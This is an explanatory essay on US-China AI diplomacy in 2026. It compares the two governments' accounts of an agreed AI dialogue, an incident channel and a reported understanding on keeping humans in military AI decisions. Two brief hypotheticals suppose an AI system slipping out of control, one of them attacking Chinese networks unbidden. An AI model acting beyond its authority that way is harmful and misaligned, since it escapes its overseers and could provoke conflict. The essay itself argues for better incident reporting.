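Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the same two measures in almost identical words, judging by the extracts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

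The channel could help prevent an accidental war. If an AI system got out of control and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each country would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

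On 26 September, hours after the White House announced the channel, Trump told reporters that he would rather not combine AI efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI and that the US would not slow down. He was still rejecting calls for joint safety work in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

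He argues that a country in the lead has nothing to gain from opening up. He may be right about sharing American research, but his argument doesn't apply to mutual inspection, where a leader would give up some secrecy to learn what its rival was doing. He also overlooks the dangers that a lead does not remove. Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes strong joint action very difficult.

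Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne published a Reuters report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, mentions no such agreement. On AI, it reports only that Xi called for closer communication about safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

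The two governments' accounts of both meetings agree on less than the American announcements alone would suggest:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military crisis communications | Agreed to speed up the work | Agreed to conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |
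| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed | China "respects" the American term but keeps writing "AI" |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Agreed, according to Bessent | Only Xi's general call for human control |

Xi's general call is compatible with what Bessent described, so Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publish. But another country can't hold China to a promise that only an American official has announced. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced the agreement. The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Checking compliance would be extremely difficult, since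 a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

None of these measures limits what either country may build. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had again opposed worldwide rules. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this competition and the military understanding, and there need not be one, since rivals can agree on how to use a weapon while both keep trying to improve it.

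Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could take a small but useful step there by defining what counts as an AI incident. If a Chinese company lost control of a system, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether to warn the United States, and the warning could reveal how advanced the system was. Neither government has published anything that requires Beijing to give such a warning.
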